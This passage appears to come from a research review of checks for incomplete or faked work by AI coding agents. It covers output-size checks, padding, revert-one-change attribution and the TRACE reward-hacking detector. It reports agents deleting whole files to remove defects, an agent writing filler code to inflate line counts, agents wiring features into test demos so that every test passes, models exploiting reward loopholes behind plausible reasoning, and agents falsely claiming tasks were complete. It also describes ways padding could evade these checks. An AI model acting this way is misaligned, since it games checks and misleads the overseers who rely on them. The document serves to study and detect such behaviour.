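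If a minimum-size rule counts only added lines, a correct fix that only deletes code scores zero, and if it counts net growth, the score is negative. Either way, an agent that adds a guard instead scores higher. Counting deleted lines as well solves this problem, but it lets an agent make its work look larger by deleting code unnecessarily. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair defects that the researchers had planted in pull requests, and they often removed a defect by deleting a whole file that the pull request had added. When the researchers turned off a check for this, Claude Sonnet's deletions rose from 2 to 29 in 125 runs. Deleting a 300-line file to remove a one-line defect counts as 300 changed lines, which would clear almost any threshold.

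It is better to estimate additions and deletions separately. On a ticket to remove an old feature, the team would expect many deleted lines and few new ones, so a patch that only added 40 lines would look odd even though its total size was ordinary. Deleting a whole file would look just as odd on a repair ticket. Nobody seems to have tested this version of the check, and each count would need its own calibration.

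### Ghost engineers

Software companies have already argued about a similar check on people. In late 2024, Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch said that about 9.5% of more than 50,000 software engineers did virtually no work. These "ghost engineers" had less than a tenth of the median engineer's output. His team used a model to estimate how experts would rate the changes engineers had committed, including how long the work would have taken.

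In 404 Media's *Are Overemployed Ghost Engineers Making Six Figures to Do Nothing*, Denisov-Blanch explains that the model does more than count commits or lines. It also tries to assess the quality of the code, because engineers can inflate a commit count by adding empty lines or by making a change and then reversing it. A more serious objection is that the model evaluates only code, and an engineer who spends a month reviewing other people's work, planning a system or dealing with outages may commit almost nothing.

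Denisov-Blanch's own account supports this objection. When the team told companies about apparent ghosts, the companies quietly investigated. They sometimes replied that the person was fine, and other times were very surprised. The model's output was therefore a flag in the sense used here, and the 9.5% probably includes some false positives unless companies checked every engineer in the data.

The 9.5% figure also looks high compared with the studies of identical tasks. If engineers' output followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread would have to be about 1.76 for 9.5% of them to fall below a tenth of the median. With the 0.68 spread of Prechelt's programs, only about one in 3,000 would fall that low. Ordinary differences in how people write code can't explain most of the gap. Idleness could explain it, but so could engineers having very different jobs, and the model could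 not distinguish the two.

A team checking an agent's work knows exactly what it asked for, but it judges one result at a time. An engineer's two-line fixes and large features tend to average out over several months, which can't happen within a single ticket. Teams could get the same benefit by averaging an agent's shortfall scores over many tickets. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 in natural-log units and an agent regularly delivers half of what its tickets need. Each result would score about −0.7, which is too ordinary to flag. But the average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so an average of −0.7 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below normal. The average would hardly move, however, if the agent faked one ticket in 50 and did honest work on the rest.

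## Padding, and how to count only the changes that matter

Once a check penalises small outputs, an agent can pass it by writing more than the task needs. The 5% limit for the earlier 120-line ticket is about 15 lines, so nine extra lines would get the six-line stub past it. A language model can write nine lines in seconds, and the lines don't have to do anything. The agent needs some idea of where the limit is, but that may not be hard to find out. CleverAgents put its three-line floor in the agent's instructions, and an agent whose short attempts are repeatedly sent back could learn that longer ones are accepted.

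Padding of this kind is deliberate, but agents also write unneeded lines when nobody is measuring size, and these lines interfere with a size check too. They have been found across thousands of patches, while the clearest evidence of deliberate padding comes from three student projects.

### A size target met with filler

Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, describe a university course in which 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with coding agents. The assignment was worth 30% of the grade. The median project had 11,115 lines. The three teams that reached the target had all generated code that their applications never used.

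On one of these teams, a student told the agent that the project needed 100,000 lines and asked what to do. The agent suggested generating code automatically and wrote a script that produced thousands of nearly identical functions. When the student asked again, the agent raised the number of functions per file from 1,500 to 4,000. The working application made up 742 of the project's 137,733 lines. Another team's project had 13,000 generated tests that checked facts such as whether 179 is at most 1,000. Removing those tests and the script that wrote them reduced the project from 201,848 lines to 6,711. On the third team, the agent warned a student that creating files only to reach the target would artificially inflate the line count, but the team added 57,040 lines of filler anyway.

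The students had the incentive to pad and decided to submit the filler. The study therefore shows that agents let people pad their work with almost no effort, and that an agent may even suggest it. It doesn't show that an agent would pad its own work to get past a check, and nobody seems to have caught one doing so. But the students' padding was blatant. One team wrote "volumetric code to reach the cloc target" in a commit message, cloc being the tool that counted the lines. Nine plausible lines in an ordinary patch would be much harder to notice.

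Agents can produce this subtler padding on request. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a tool that shortens patches. To get examples of long patches, they had a language model rewrite concise developer fixes as larger patches that kept the fix. The model followed a list of common ways patches grow, such as adding needless helper functions, handling edge cases one at a time and rebuilding something the code base already provides.

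### The surplus agents write anyway

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each. To fix one bug that needed a one-line correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and data conversions that none of the tests required. Among the models whose repairs of this bug always passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their excess editing by about a third across all the bugs.

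The surplus is also large in full code bases, where such instructions seem to help less. Luo and colleagues compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. The median system made 122% more changes than the developers, and prompts that asked for minimal patches hardly reduced this. Patch size also depends on the scaffold. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied several scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*. On the same 424 tasks, patches averaged 22 changed lines with the Agentless scaffold and 474 with OpenHands, compared with 39 for the developers.

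Much of this extra material may be tests, documentation and leftover scripts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore removed new files, test changes and everything not written in Python before comparing patches. They divided the character count of each agent's patch by that of the developer's and called the result the bloat ratio. For every model, more than 15% of the successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Newer models tended to have higher ratios, but models that solved more tasks did not. Two language models judged the longer patches, and attributed the extra length to wordy code in about 60% of them and to changes beyond the request in 50 to 65%. However, the researchers instructed the judges to assume that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, so the judges probably classed some useful additions as bloat.

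The most detailed study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), examined 7,660 successful trajectories from 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 21% of what Goel and colleagues call extra edits were code. Another 61% were in test files, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments or formatting. The researchers counted every test edit as extra, including useful ones. SWE-bench also stores the developers' own tests separately from their fixes, so the 2.33 ratio compares agents' code and tests with developers' code alone. Excluding test files, the median model's ratio was 1.09, and for code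 alone it was 0.86.

The 0.86 seems to conflict with the bloat ratios because unusual patches affect the two measures differently. Wang and colleagues' average gives each task equal weight, so a few patches many times longer than the developer's raise it considerably. Goel and colleagues divided each model's total lines of code by the developers' total. On a typical task in their data, the agent and the developer changed about the same amount of code.

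### How surplus hides a missing core

Padding that always doubled the size of a solution would do little harm, because a team calibrating on the agent's past work would expect the larger size. But an agent can write the padding without the core. In Goel and colleagues' SWE-bench data, about 60% of the lines that agents changed were in test files. Suppose an agent usually delivers 100 lines for a certain kind of ticket, 60 of them tests, and this time it writes the tests but not the feature. With a spread of 1.27, its 60 lines give a shortfall score of −0.4, which is ordinary. Counting only code outside test files would give a size of zero.

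A line count that leaves out tests can still include padding. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran against a demonstration application meant to use the library. When agents could run the tests while they worked, some wrote the sorting, selection and resizing directly into the demonstration. In one run with GPT-5.5, the library had its own code for all three, but the demonstration never called it, and every test passed. A line count would have included the unused library as ordinary source code.

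Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the library. When they replaced its resizing code with code that did nothing, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run with Claude Opus 4.7 where the demonstration did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

### Reverting one change at a time

Goel and colleagues apply the same idea to every part of a patch. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), has four steps:

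1. Replay the agent's recorded edits to rebuild the patch, keeping track of which step wrote each line.
2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines, and a completely new file counts as one unit.
3. Revert one unit, keep all the others, and rerun the task's tests.
4. Count the unit as needed if a test now fails. Then restore it and repeat the process for the next unit.

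The result is a score called necessity precision:

NP = number of needed units / total number of units

One of Goel and colleagues' examples is a function called `parse_date`, which should return nothing when it receives an empty string but raises an error instead. The agent's patch has four units: a check on the input's type, a debugging message, the actual fix, and a renamed variable. The test fails only if the fix is reverted, so one unit in four is needed and NP is 0.25. If the units have three, one, two and four lines respectively, only two of the ten changed lines are needed.

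For a size check, the number of needed lines is more useful than NP, because a two-line fragment that some test depends on has a perfect NP of 1 no matter how much of the task is missing. Before using this count, a team would have to recalibrate its expected sizes in needed lines. Goel and colleagues did not use the method this way, so its accuracy for detecting undone work is unknown.

They used it to compare agents with developers. Counting only units of code, they found an average NP on SWE-bench Verified of 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more. These averages are high partly because a patch with only one unit of code automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches had only one. Among patches with several units, developers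 averaged 0.73 and agents about 0.75.

On DeepSWE, where most tasks ask for new features, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. Code made up 58% of the extra edits, tests 26%, and documentation 12%. A filter that ignores tests and documentation would remove about three-quarters of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified but only about 38% on DeepSWE. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, so this problem may persist as agents improve.

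### What counts as needed

Whether agents or developers write less unneeded code depends on how need is judged. Judged by the task's tests alone, a third of the developers' own units of code were unneeded, but those tests don't cover everything a fix should do. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write small programs that ran the changed code with and without each apparently unneeded unit. Under their stricter standard, a unit also counts as needed if it makes the code behave as the developer's version does.

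This raised the developers' average to 0.970 and the agents' to 0.925, so agents went from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5. But the stricter standard favours developers, because it compares their code with itself. An agent's extra check for unusual inputs may be sensible but still count as unneeded because the developer left it out. When Goel and colleagues counted any change in behaviour as needed, agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 to 0.970. The results support the view that agents' code is roughly as necessary as developers' code, but they don't firmly establish which is ahead.

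Necessity, meaning whether the tests need a unit of code, measures something that size misses. Goel and colleagues tested how well each measure picked out units of agents' code outside every function the developer had changed, because a developer would probably not have written those units. They scored each measure by how often it ranked such a unit above one inside those functions, so guessing scores 0.5. Necessity scored 0.718 and size scored 0.478. Even so, fewer than half of the units that the method flagged as unneeded were outside those functions.

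### When the method fails

Goel and colleagues applied DRA only to patches that already passed the task's tests. In the `parse_date` example, if the agent had left out the two-line fix, the patch would still have had eight of its ten lines, but the test would have failed before anyone reverted anything. DRA would then have had no working result to judge each unit against. It would also have been unnecessary, because the failed test already shows that the task is unfinished.

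Reverting changes is therefore most useful when incomplete or inflated work passes its tests, as with the unused library. It would also expose the students' filler, because removing thousands of uncalled functions would not affect any test of the application.

The method also works badly without good tests, and a team assigning a new ticket rarely has a complete set in advance. Goel and colleagues tried to remove unneeded code using only the agent's tests and the code base's existing ones. They could do this for 2,495 of 6,724 patches, since the others had no suitable test command or failed an initial check. This approach removed 67% of the unneeded units, but more than half of the units it removed were needed under the stricter standard, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. In a size check, these mistakes would make honest solutions look too small.

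An agent's own tests can also make unnecessary code look necessary. If an agent writes an unneeded function and a test for it, removing the function makes the test fail. In a simulated cleanup that kept any code the tests depended on, 617 of 2,717 unneeded units survived because of the agent's own tests. Goel and colleagues also asked models to justify each part of their patches and drop what they couldn't justify. This removed less of the needed code, but it found only 36% of the unneeded units.

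Reverting changes one at a time can give the wrong answer when they affect each other. Suppose a patch contains two checks, either of which is enough to prevent an error. The tests pass when either one is reverted, so both look unneeded, even though removing both would bring the error back. Leaving each unneeded unit out while testing the rest avoids this mistake, because the second check becomes necessary once the first is gone. The opposite mistake, counting unneeded changes as needed, is more useful to an agent that pads its work. The agent could send a result through five functions that each pass it on unchanged. Removing any one of them would break the program, so all five would look needed. Filler inside a new file would also look needed if the file contained anything useful, because the whole file is reverted as one unit.

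Finally, each unit requires another run of the tests. Patches averaged about 4.5 units on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE. If the tests took ten minutes, a typical DeepSWE patch would need more than four and a half hours of computing, although a team could run many of the tests at once. It would make sense to reserve the method for large or important changes, after faster filters have removed the obvious surplus.

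### Cheaper filters

A simple filter excludes certain kinds of lines from the count without running any code. Each filter can remove honest work as well as filler, and an agent can get around each one in some way. Most of the workarounds below are inferred from how the filters work, not observed in agents.

| What the filter ignores | How an agent could get around it | Honest work it could miss |
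|---|---|---|
| Comments, blank lines and formatting | Calculate values that nothing uses | Documentation |
| Test files | Put the filler in ordinary source files | A ticket that asks for tests |
| Generated files and outside libraries | Save generated code as ordinary source code | Generated code that the ticket requires |
| Duplicated code | Write each copy slightly differently | Similar forms or translations |
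| Code that nothing reaches | Call it once and ignore the result | Code that a framework starts automatically |

The student projects show that basic filters do little against deliberate padding. The official count already excluded outside libraries, build files, documentation and data, but all three teams' filler still passed as code. Pinto and colleagues needed stronger checks to find it. To detect duplicates, they replaced names and numbers with placeholders and looked for repeated sequences of 100 tokens, so functions numbered from 1 to 4,000 still matched. They also looked for files that the application never reached and tests that imported none of its code.

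These stronger checks produced many false alarms. They flagged apparently unreachable files in 17 of the 18 projects, and tests that imported no application code in 11. Outside the three padded projects, every suspicious file had a legitimate purpose. Some were framework entry points or database migrations, and some tests reached the application through its web interface instead of importing it. A size check that automatically subtracted all these files would have penalised many honest teams.

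Measuring edits by something other than lines prevents some of the easiest padding. Zhu and colleagues count changed tokens after removing comments and formatting, so spreading one statement over five lines doesn't make an edit larger. Goel and colleagues compare the structure of the code before and after each edit to a Python file, which lets them ignore changes to comments, spacing and docstrings. Both methods would still count an unused calculation.

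The filters are still worthwhile despite these weaknesses, because most surplus is probably not an attempt to defeat them. A team could also keep the raw count alongside the filtered one and investigate any large difference. In the project with 742 working lines, even a rough filter for unused code would have shown that almost everything was filler.

A filtered count still doesn't measure quality. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, excludes blank lines, comments, build files and outside libraries from its line counts. The two configurations whose games players liked best had the smallest code bases, with medians below 3,000 lines. A size check should therefore flag only results below the expected range and give no extra credit to those above it.

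### If size becomes a reward

Padding is a greater risk when a team uses the size check in training than when it uses the check only to choose work for review. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scores well more likely. If outputs below the expected size lost points, a padded attempt would score better than an honest short one, so training would make padding more common even if the model padded only occasionally at first. An automatic penalty would also apply to a correct two-line fix, which a reviewer who sees the flag can recognise as correct.

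Direct evidence on padding in diffs is lacking, but researchers have rewarded models for writing longer answers or longer reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model eventually lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. A penalty for repeated sequences of words reduced this. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), some outputs reached the required length with line breaks or repeated characters. But a repetition penalty may only lead to padding that is harder to detect. The model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) sometimes inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages even though its training penalised repetition.

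Rewarding length doesn't always have this effect, which probably depends on the details of the training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a model trained on mathematics with rewards for format and length repeated itself heavily at first, but the repetition fell sharply after 15 training steps and stayed low. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, attributes repetition to rewarding surface features while penalizing departures from the original model too weakly. It also warns that some ways of averaging the training objective make correct answers longer without improving them, even when nothing rewards length directly.

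Training can also push sizes down. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to make smaller repairs. On kinds of bugs it had not trained on, the model fixed 78% with little excess editing. Luo and colleagues' patch-shortening tool cut the average amount of change from 242% above the developers' level to 4% above it, without reducing the number of solved tasks. The other methods they tried, including prompts, also made patches smaller but solved 49 to 217 fewer tasks. Rewarding small patches without protecting correctness would therefore encourage the omissions that a size check is meant to find. Reducing padding should make missing code easier to notice, but only after the team recalibrates its expected sizes.

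Keeping size out of the reward doesn't completely remove the pressure to pad. Suppose a team uses the size check only to choose which training attempts to inspect, and deducts points only when an inspection finds undone work. Padded fakes would still be inspected less often than short ones, so they would keep their points more often and training would favour them. Also inspecting a random sample of the unflagged attempts would weaken this advantage, but removing it would require inspecting large and small outputs equally often, which would make the size check pointless.

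## Measuring the effort an agent spent instead of the size of its output

A diff is easy to pad, so a team that has the agent's trajectory might instead judge the agent's effort by counting steps or tokens, or by examining how much it reasoned before answering. Very low effort sometimes reveals missing work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was supposed to carry out a research project but stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it output a message saying it was ready for its next instruction.

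Few unfinished runs are this obvious. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 71% of them the agent ended the run itself while required work was still open, but only 3% of these early finishes contained no operations. A check for near-zero effort would therefore catch very few of these early finishes. The agents' own reports were little help either, since 32% of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete came from runs that had missed a required outcome. A useful check needs some estimate of how much effort the task required.

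### Trajectory length and difficulty

On coding benchmarks, failed runs are usually longer than successful ones, even though an agent that skips work should take fewer steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three agents on two collections of software issues, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by between 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) and 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified, where successes averaged 54 steps and failures 99). In four of the six, the shortest run was a success. Taken at face value, these results make a short run a good sign. An agent that has found the bug can fix it and stop, while one that hasn't may keep searching and rewriting.

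Other kinds of agent show much the same pattern. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of four sets of tool-use tasks. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, success peaked at a small number of steps and then declined steadily. But very short runs tended to fail because the agent answered too early, so the shortest runs can be suspicious even where short runs generally do well.

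All these averages mix easy and hard tasks. Hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail on them more often, so failed runs would be longer even if the number of steps had nothing to do with success on any given task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separated out the effect of task difficulty using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were 14.0% to 111.9% longer than its successful ones. But when agents were compared on the same tasks, using the 416 that some had solved and others had not, those that succeeded took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks. The paper reports that successful runs were 10.0% longer overall, but these averages make them 11% longer; 10% is how much shorter the failed runs were.

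An invented agent shows how both results can hold at once. It attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

| Tasks | Successful runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard | 30 | 66 | 70 | 60 |
| All | 120 | 33 | 80 | 55 |

On easy and hard tasks alike, successful runs are 10% longer than failed ones. When the tasks are pooled, failed runs are 67% longer, because most failures come from hard tasks and most successes from easy ones. A 25-step run is ordinary for an easy task but very short for a hard one, and comparing it with the overall average would hide this. Expected effort, like expected size, therefore has to depend on the task. The shortfall score works the same way with steps or tokens in place of lines.

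The reversal is weaker evidence for such a check than it looks. It comes from comparing different agents on the same task, and the agents that solve a contested task tend to be the better ones, which may take more steps for unrelated reasons. Each agent also attempted each task only once, whereas a team judging whether a run was too short would want to compare it with other runs by the same agent on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for eight models. They ran each model four times on each of 500 tasks and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

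So a run that uses little effort for its task is more likely to have failed, as a check for undone work requires, but only slightly. None of these studies separated agents that skipped work from agents that tried and failed, and the second group probably accounts for most of the failures on these benchmarks.

### What a step or token count leaves out

An agent's effort varies by chance even when the task stays the same. In the data from Bai and colleagues, the longest of a task's four runs used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, although some runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. A twofold range across four runs corresponds to a log-scale spread of roughly 0.34, which is similar to the spread in length among programs written to one specification. Predicting the typical effort for a task is probably the larger difficulty, as it is with output size.

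Human estimates of how long a task will take are poor predictors of an agent's token use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between token use and annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer. Of the tasks rated at more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Token use also depends heavily on the agent. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the tasks that every model solved. A team would therefore need a separate baseline for each agent configuration.

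A measure of effort would also need a consistent unit. *DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to install and run research software, reports that Grok-4.20 issued only 10.4 commands per task, but that these contained 115.3 sub-commands because it chained many operations together. Someone counting only commands might conclude that it had put in very little effort.

How an agent uses its steps may be more informative than how many it takes. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that attempted a one-line fix to the web framework Django. One, running Claude 4 Sonnet, took 37 actions, made a single edit and tested it several times. The other, running GPT-4, took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), and so did those that used a larger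 share of their steps for testing (0.50).

However, each agent had similar habits on every task, so these correlations help to tell good agents from bad ones but may help little in choosing which of one agent's runs to inspect. Even among agents there are exceptions, such as one that solved 78% of the tasks while spending about 0.1% of its steps on testing.

Sometimes the right decision is to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives agents tasks with obstacles they cannot remove and reports of defects that are already gone. It argues that step counts and final patches are not enough to judge whether an agent stopped at the right time. It marks the step where the agent had seen enough evidence to justify stopping, then checks whether the agent gave up before then or carried on long after. This is a much better test than a step count, but someone has to know in advance what the obstacle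 is and what evidence would reveal it.

### Agents' forecasts of their own effort

A team could ask the agent to estimate how much effort a task will take before starting it. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code base and then predict its token use. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, and all eight models underestimated. Input tokens, which include everything the agent reads and rereads, were generally harder to predict than output tokens. The forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

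Models remain optimistic after they start work. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models at each turn how much more of their budget they would need, in settings ranging from a box-pushing puzzle to warehouse management. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget.

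The ranges agents give for their own token use are also too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' 90% ranges, given before the run, contained the actual token use only 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model trained on past runs contained it 82.0% of the time. Before the run, the trained model's single estimate was on average no more accurate than that of the best rival method, but it became much more accurate once it could use the agent's first steps. The updated forecast helps with budgeting but not with detecting skipped work, because if the agent is already skipping work in those first steps, the forecast will predict low token use.

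By contrast, models tend to overestimate how long tasks take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, the median ratio of estimated to actual time was 3.6 for GPT-4o and 6.1 for GPT-5. Two small open models guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant correlation with the actual times. GPT-5 seems to have judged tasks by how hard they sounded. In 11 pairs where the task with the harder label finished sooner, it correctly identified the longer task only twice. Estimates made afterwards were no better, and GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer models' estimates scale better with their actual running times, though most were still too high.

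These biases would have opposite effects on a check. If an agent forecasts half the tokens it needs, a run that does half the work will look complete. If it forecasts six times the real duration, every honest run will look as if the agent skipped five-sixths of the work. Calibration against past runs can remove a constant bias, but with a correlation of 0.39, most of the uncertainty would remain.

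### How TRACE measures reasoning effort

An agent can also pad its activity, by rereading files or writing longer reasoning, as easily as it can pad code. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a measure that such padding does not easily fool. They wanted to detect implicit reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to its reward but writes reasoning that looks like honest work. They assume that the shortcut is usually easier than the task, so a cheating model needs little of the reasoning it writes. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how little:

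1. The model answers a question in the normal way, writing out its reasoning and then its answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning at several percentages of its length.
3. At each cut, they add markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, which forces the model to answer at once.
4. They score the forced answers with the reward used in training, including any loophole, and take the average. In mathematics they sampled five answers at each cut. In code they sampled one program and used the share of tests it passed, or full marks if it exploited the loophole.
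5. They plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

In symbols, if R(p) is the average reward when the model has to answer after a fraction p of its reasoning:

TRACE score = ∫₀¹ R(p) dp

Suppose the reasoning is cut at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. An honest model might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later cut. Its area would be 0.975, and this higher score indicates lower effort.

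Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning, when they assume it has not yet learned to cheat. They take this average to reflect normal effort on the easiest problems. TRACE flags a response if the trained model needs even less of its reasoning than that on a harder question. The threshold resembles an expected-effort prior, but it is a single number for every question, so it has the same weakness as expecting one size for every task.

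Reasoning length could not have distinguished the cheating models from the honest ones. It changed in similar ways in both as training progressed, because the cheating models still wrote out complete derivations. In one case, the reward accepted any negative number as a correct answer. The model worked through the problem, concluded that n was 22, and answered −22. The length of that reasoning would not have looked unusual. But models trained this way consistently gave negative answers when forced to answer earlier, so they already earned the reward.

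TRACE resembles reverting code changes one at a time, since both remove part of the work and check whether the result still holds. Extra reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer would make a cheating model easier to catch, because the reward would become available at a smaller percentage of the total reasoning, which raises its TRACE score.

### How well it detects cheating

Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics and programming problems. The first was a leaked answer. In mathematics, the correct answer appeared in front of the question, where it looked like a problem number. In programming, the prompt included a correct solution and an instruction not to use it, or to admit using it. The second was a faulty reward that accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing the keyword `else`.

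The researchers then trained models, mostly versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, until these earned more reward than models trained without a loophole. To decide which answers came from cheating, they either replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed, or rescored the model's answer without the fault in the reward.

The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cheating answers caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one experiment, they tested a three-billion-parameter model that had trained on leaked answers, using questions with and without those answers. In mathematics, TRACE scored almost 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6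 and the monitor below 0.1, because the reasoning gave a plausible justification for the copied program. When only part of the mathematics training data contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

TRACE scores could also help a team find a loophole it doesn't know about. The researchers sorted answers into two groups by score and showed both groups to a language model, which worked out that the problem numbers revealed the answers. The model did not find this when the researchers grouped the answers by the monitor's verdicts instead.

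A later test by a different team supports the main result but makes the figures for code look less impressive. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tried TRACE on three models with three or four billion parameters, against a GPT-4o monitor. Their open hint was a sentence attributing the correct answer to a Stanford professor. These are the ranges of F1 across the three models:

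| Loophole | TRACE, mathematics | Monitor, mathematics | TRACE, code | Monitor, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hint | 0.66–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Hint without any label | 0.85–0.94 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Faulty reward | 0.84–0.94 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.38–0.52 |

TRACE was clearly better when the shortcut was not announced, but it had almost no advantage in code experiments with an open hint. Across the code experiments, it scored a cheating answer above an honest one 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that code is harder because the answers are longer, so the method may struggle with whole patches. They also tuned the threshold on labelled examples, which a team looking for unknown loopholes would not have. F1 would be lower wherever cheating is rarer than in these tests, because a larger share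 of the flags would be wrong.

TRACE is slow because it needs several forced answers at every cut. It also needs a way to score them, and a team checking a new ticket may have no reliable tests for that. Two later methods don't need a score. Zhang and colleagues measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are just before it begins its answer, which was about 15 times faster than TRACE and somewhat more accurate on code. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead record how early the forced answers match the model's own final answer. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without the answer in the prompt. The median point at which at least four of five forced answers matched was 3% of the way through the reasoning with the answer supplied and 73% without it. Both methods detect early decisions, which are not always dishonest.

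### Where the method breaks down

The cheating models tested in these three studies had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted all the loopholes themselves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real loopholes are likely to be subtler. They found that the monitor did worse against stronger cheating models, whose reasoning was more convincing. TRACE does not depend on the monitor's judgement, so it may be less affected, but the experiments don't show how it performs on the much larger models that people use as agents.

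The method also needs tasks that require written reasoning. If a model can answer a question immediately or guess from a list of options, an honest response gets a high score too. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models often settled on their final answer early and kept writing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the accuracy of forced answers started lower and rose gradually. In the original TRACE experiments, one of the smallest models learned to exploit the `else` loophole without writing any reasoning, so there was no reasoning to truncate.

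Overthinking causes a similar error on tasks that do need reasoning. A model may reach the answer without using a loophole and then spend pages rechecking it, so a small first part of the text is enough to earn the reward. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not try, comparing the trained and untrained models on questions known to be free of loopholes and adjusting the threshold for any general rise in the score.

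If the untrained model already copies answers it finds in a prompt, its average score will be too high a baseline, and TRACE will miss later cheating. A size check has the same problem when its reference class includes stubs, and the proposed remedies are similar: a small set of verified examples, or a percentile instead of the average.

Some cheating takes effort. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, models took longer to learn the shortcut and then had to work out the calculation in their reasoning, where a monitor could see it. An agent that spends an hour extracting hidden source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol might in METR's tests, could also score high on any measure of effort.

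TRACE and a size check would catch different kinds of undone work. A size check misses a copied solution, but TRACE could catch it because the solution earns reward early. A stub that fails its tests earns no reward at any cut, so its TRACE score is zero, the same as for maximum effort. A size check might flag that stub immediately.

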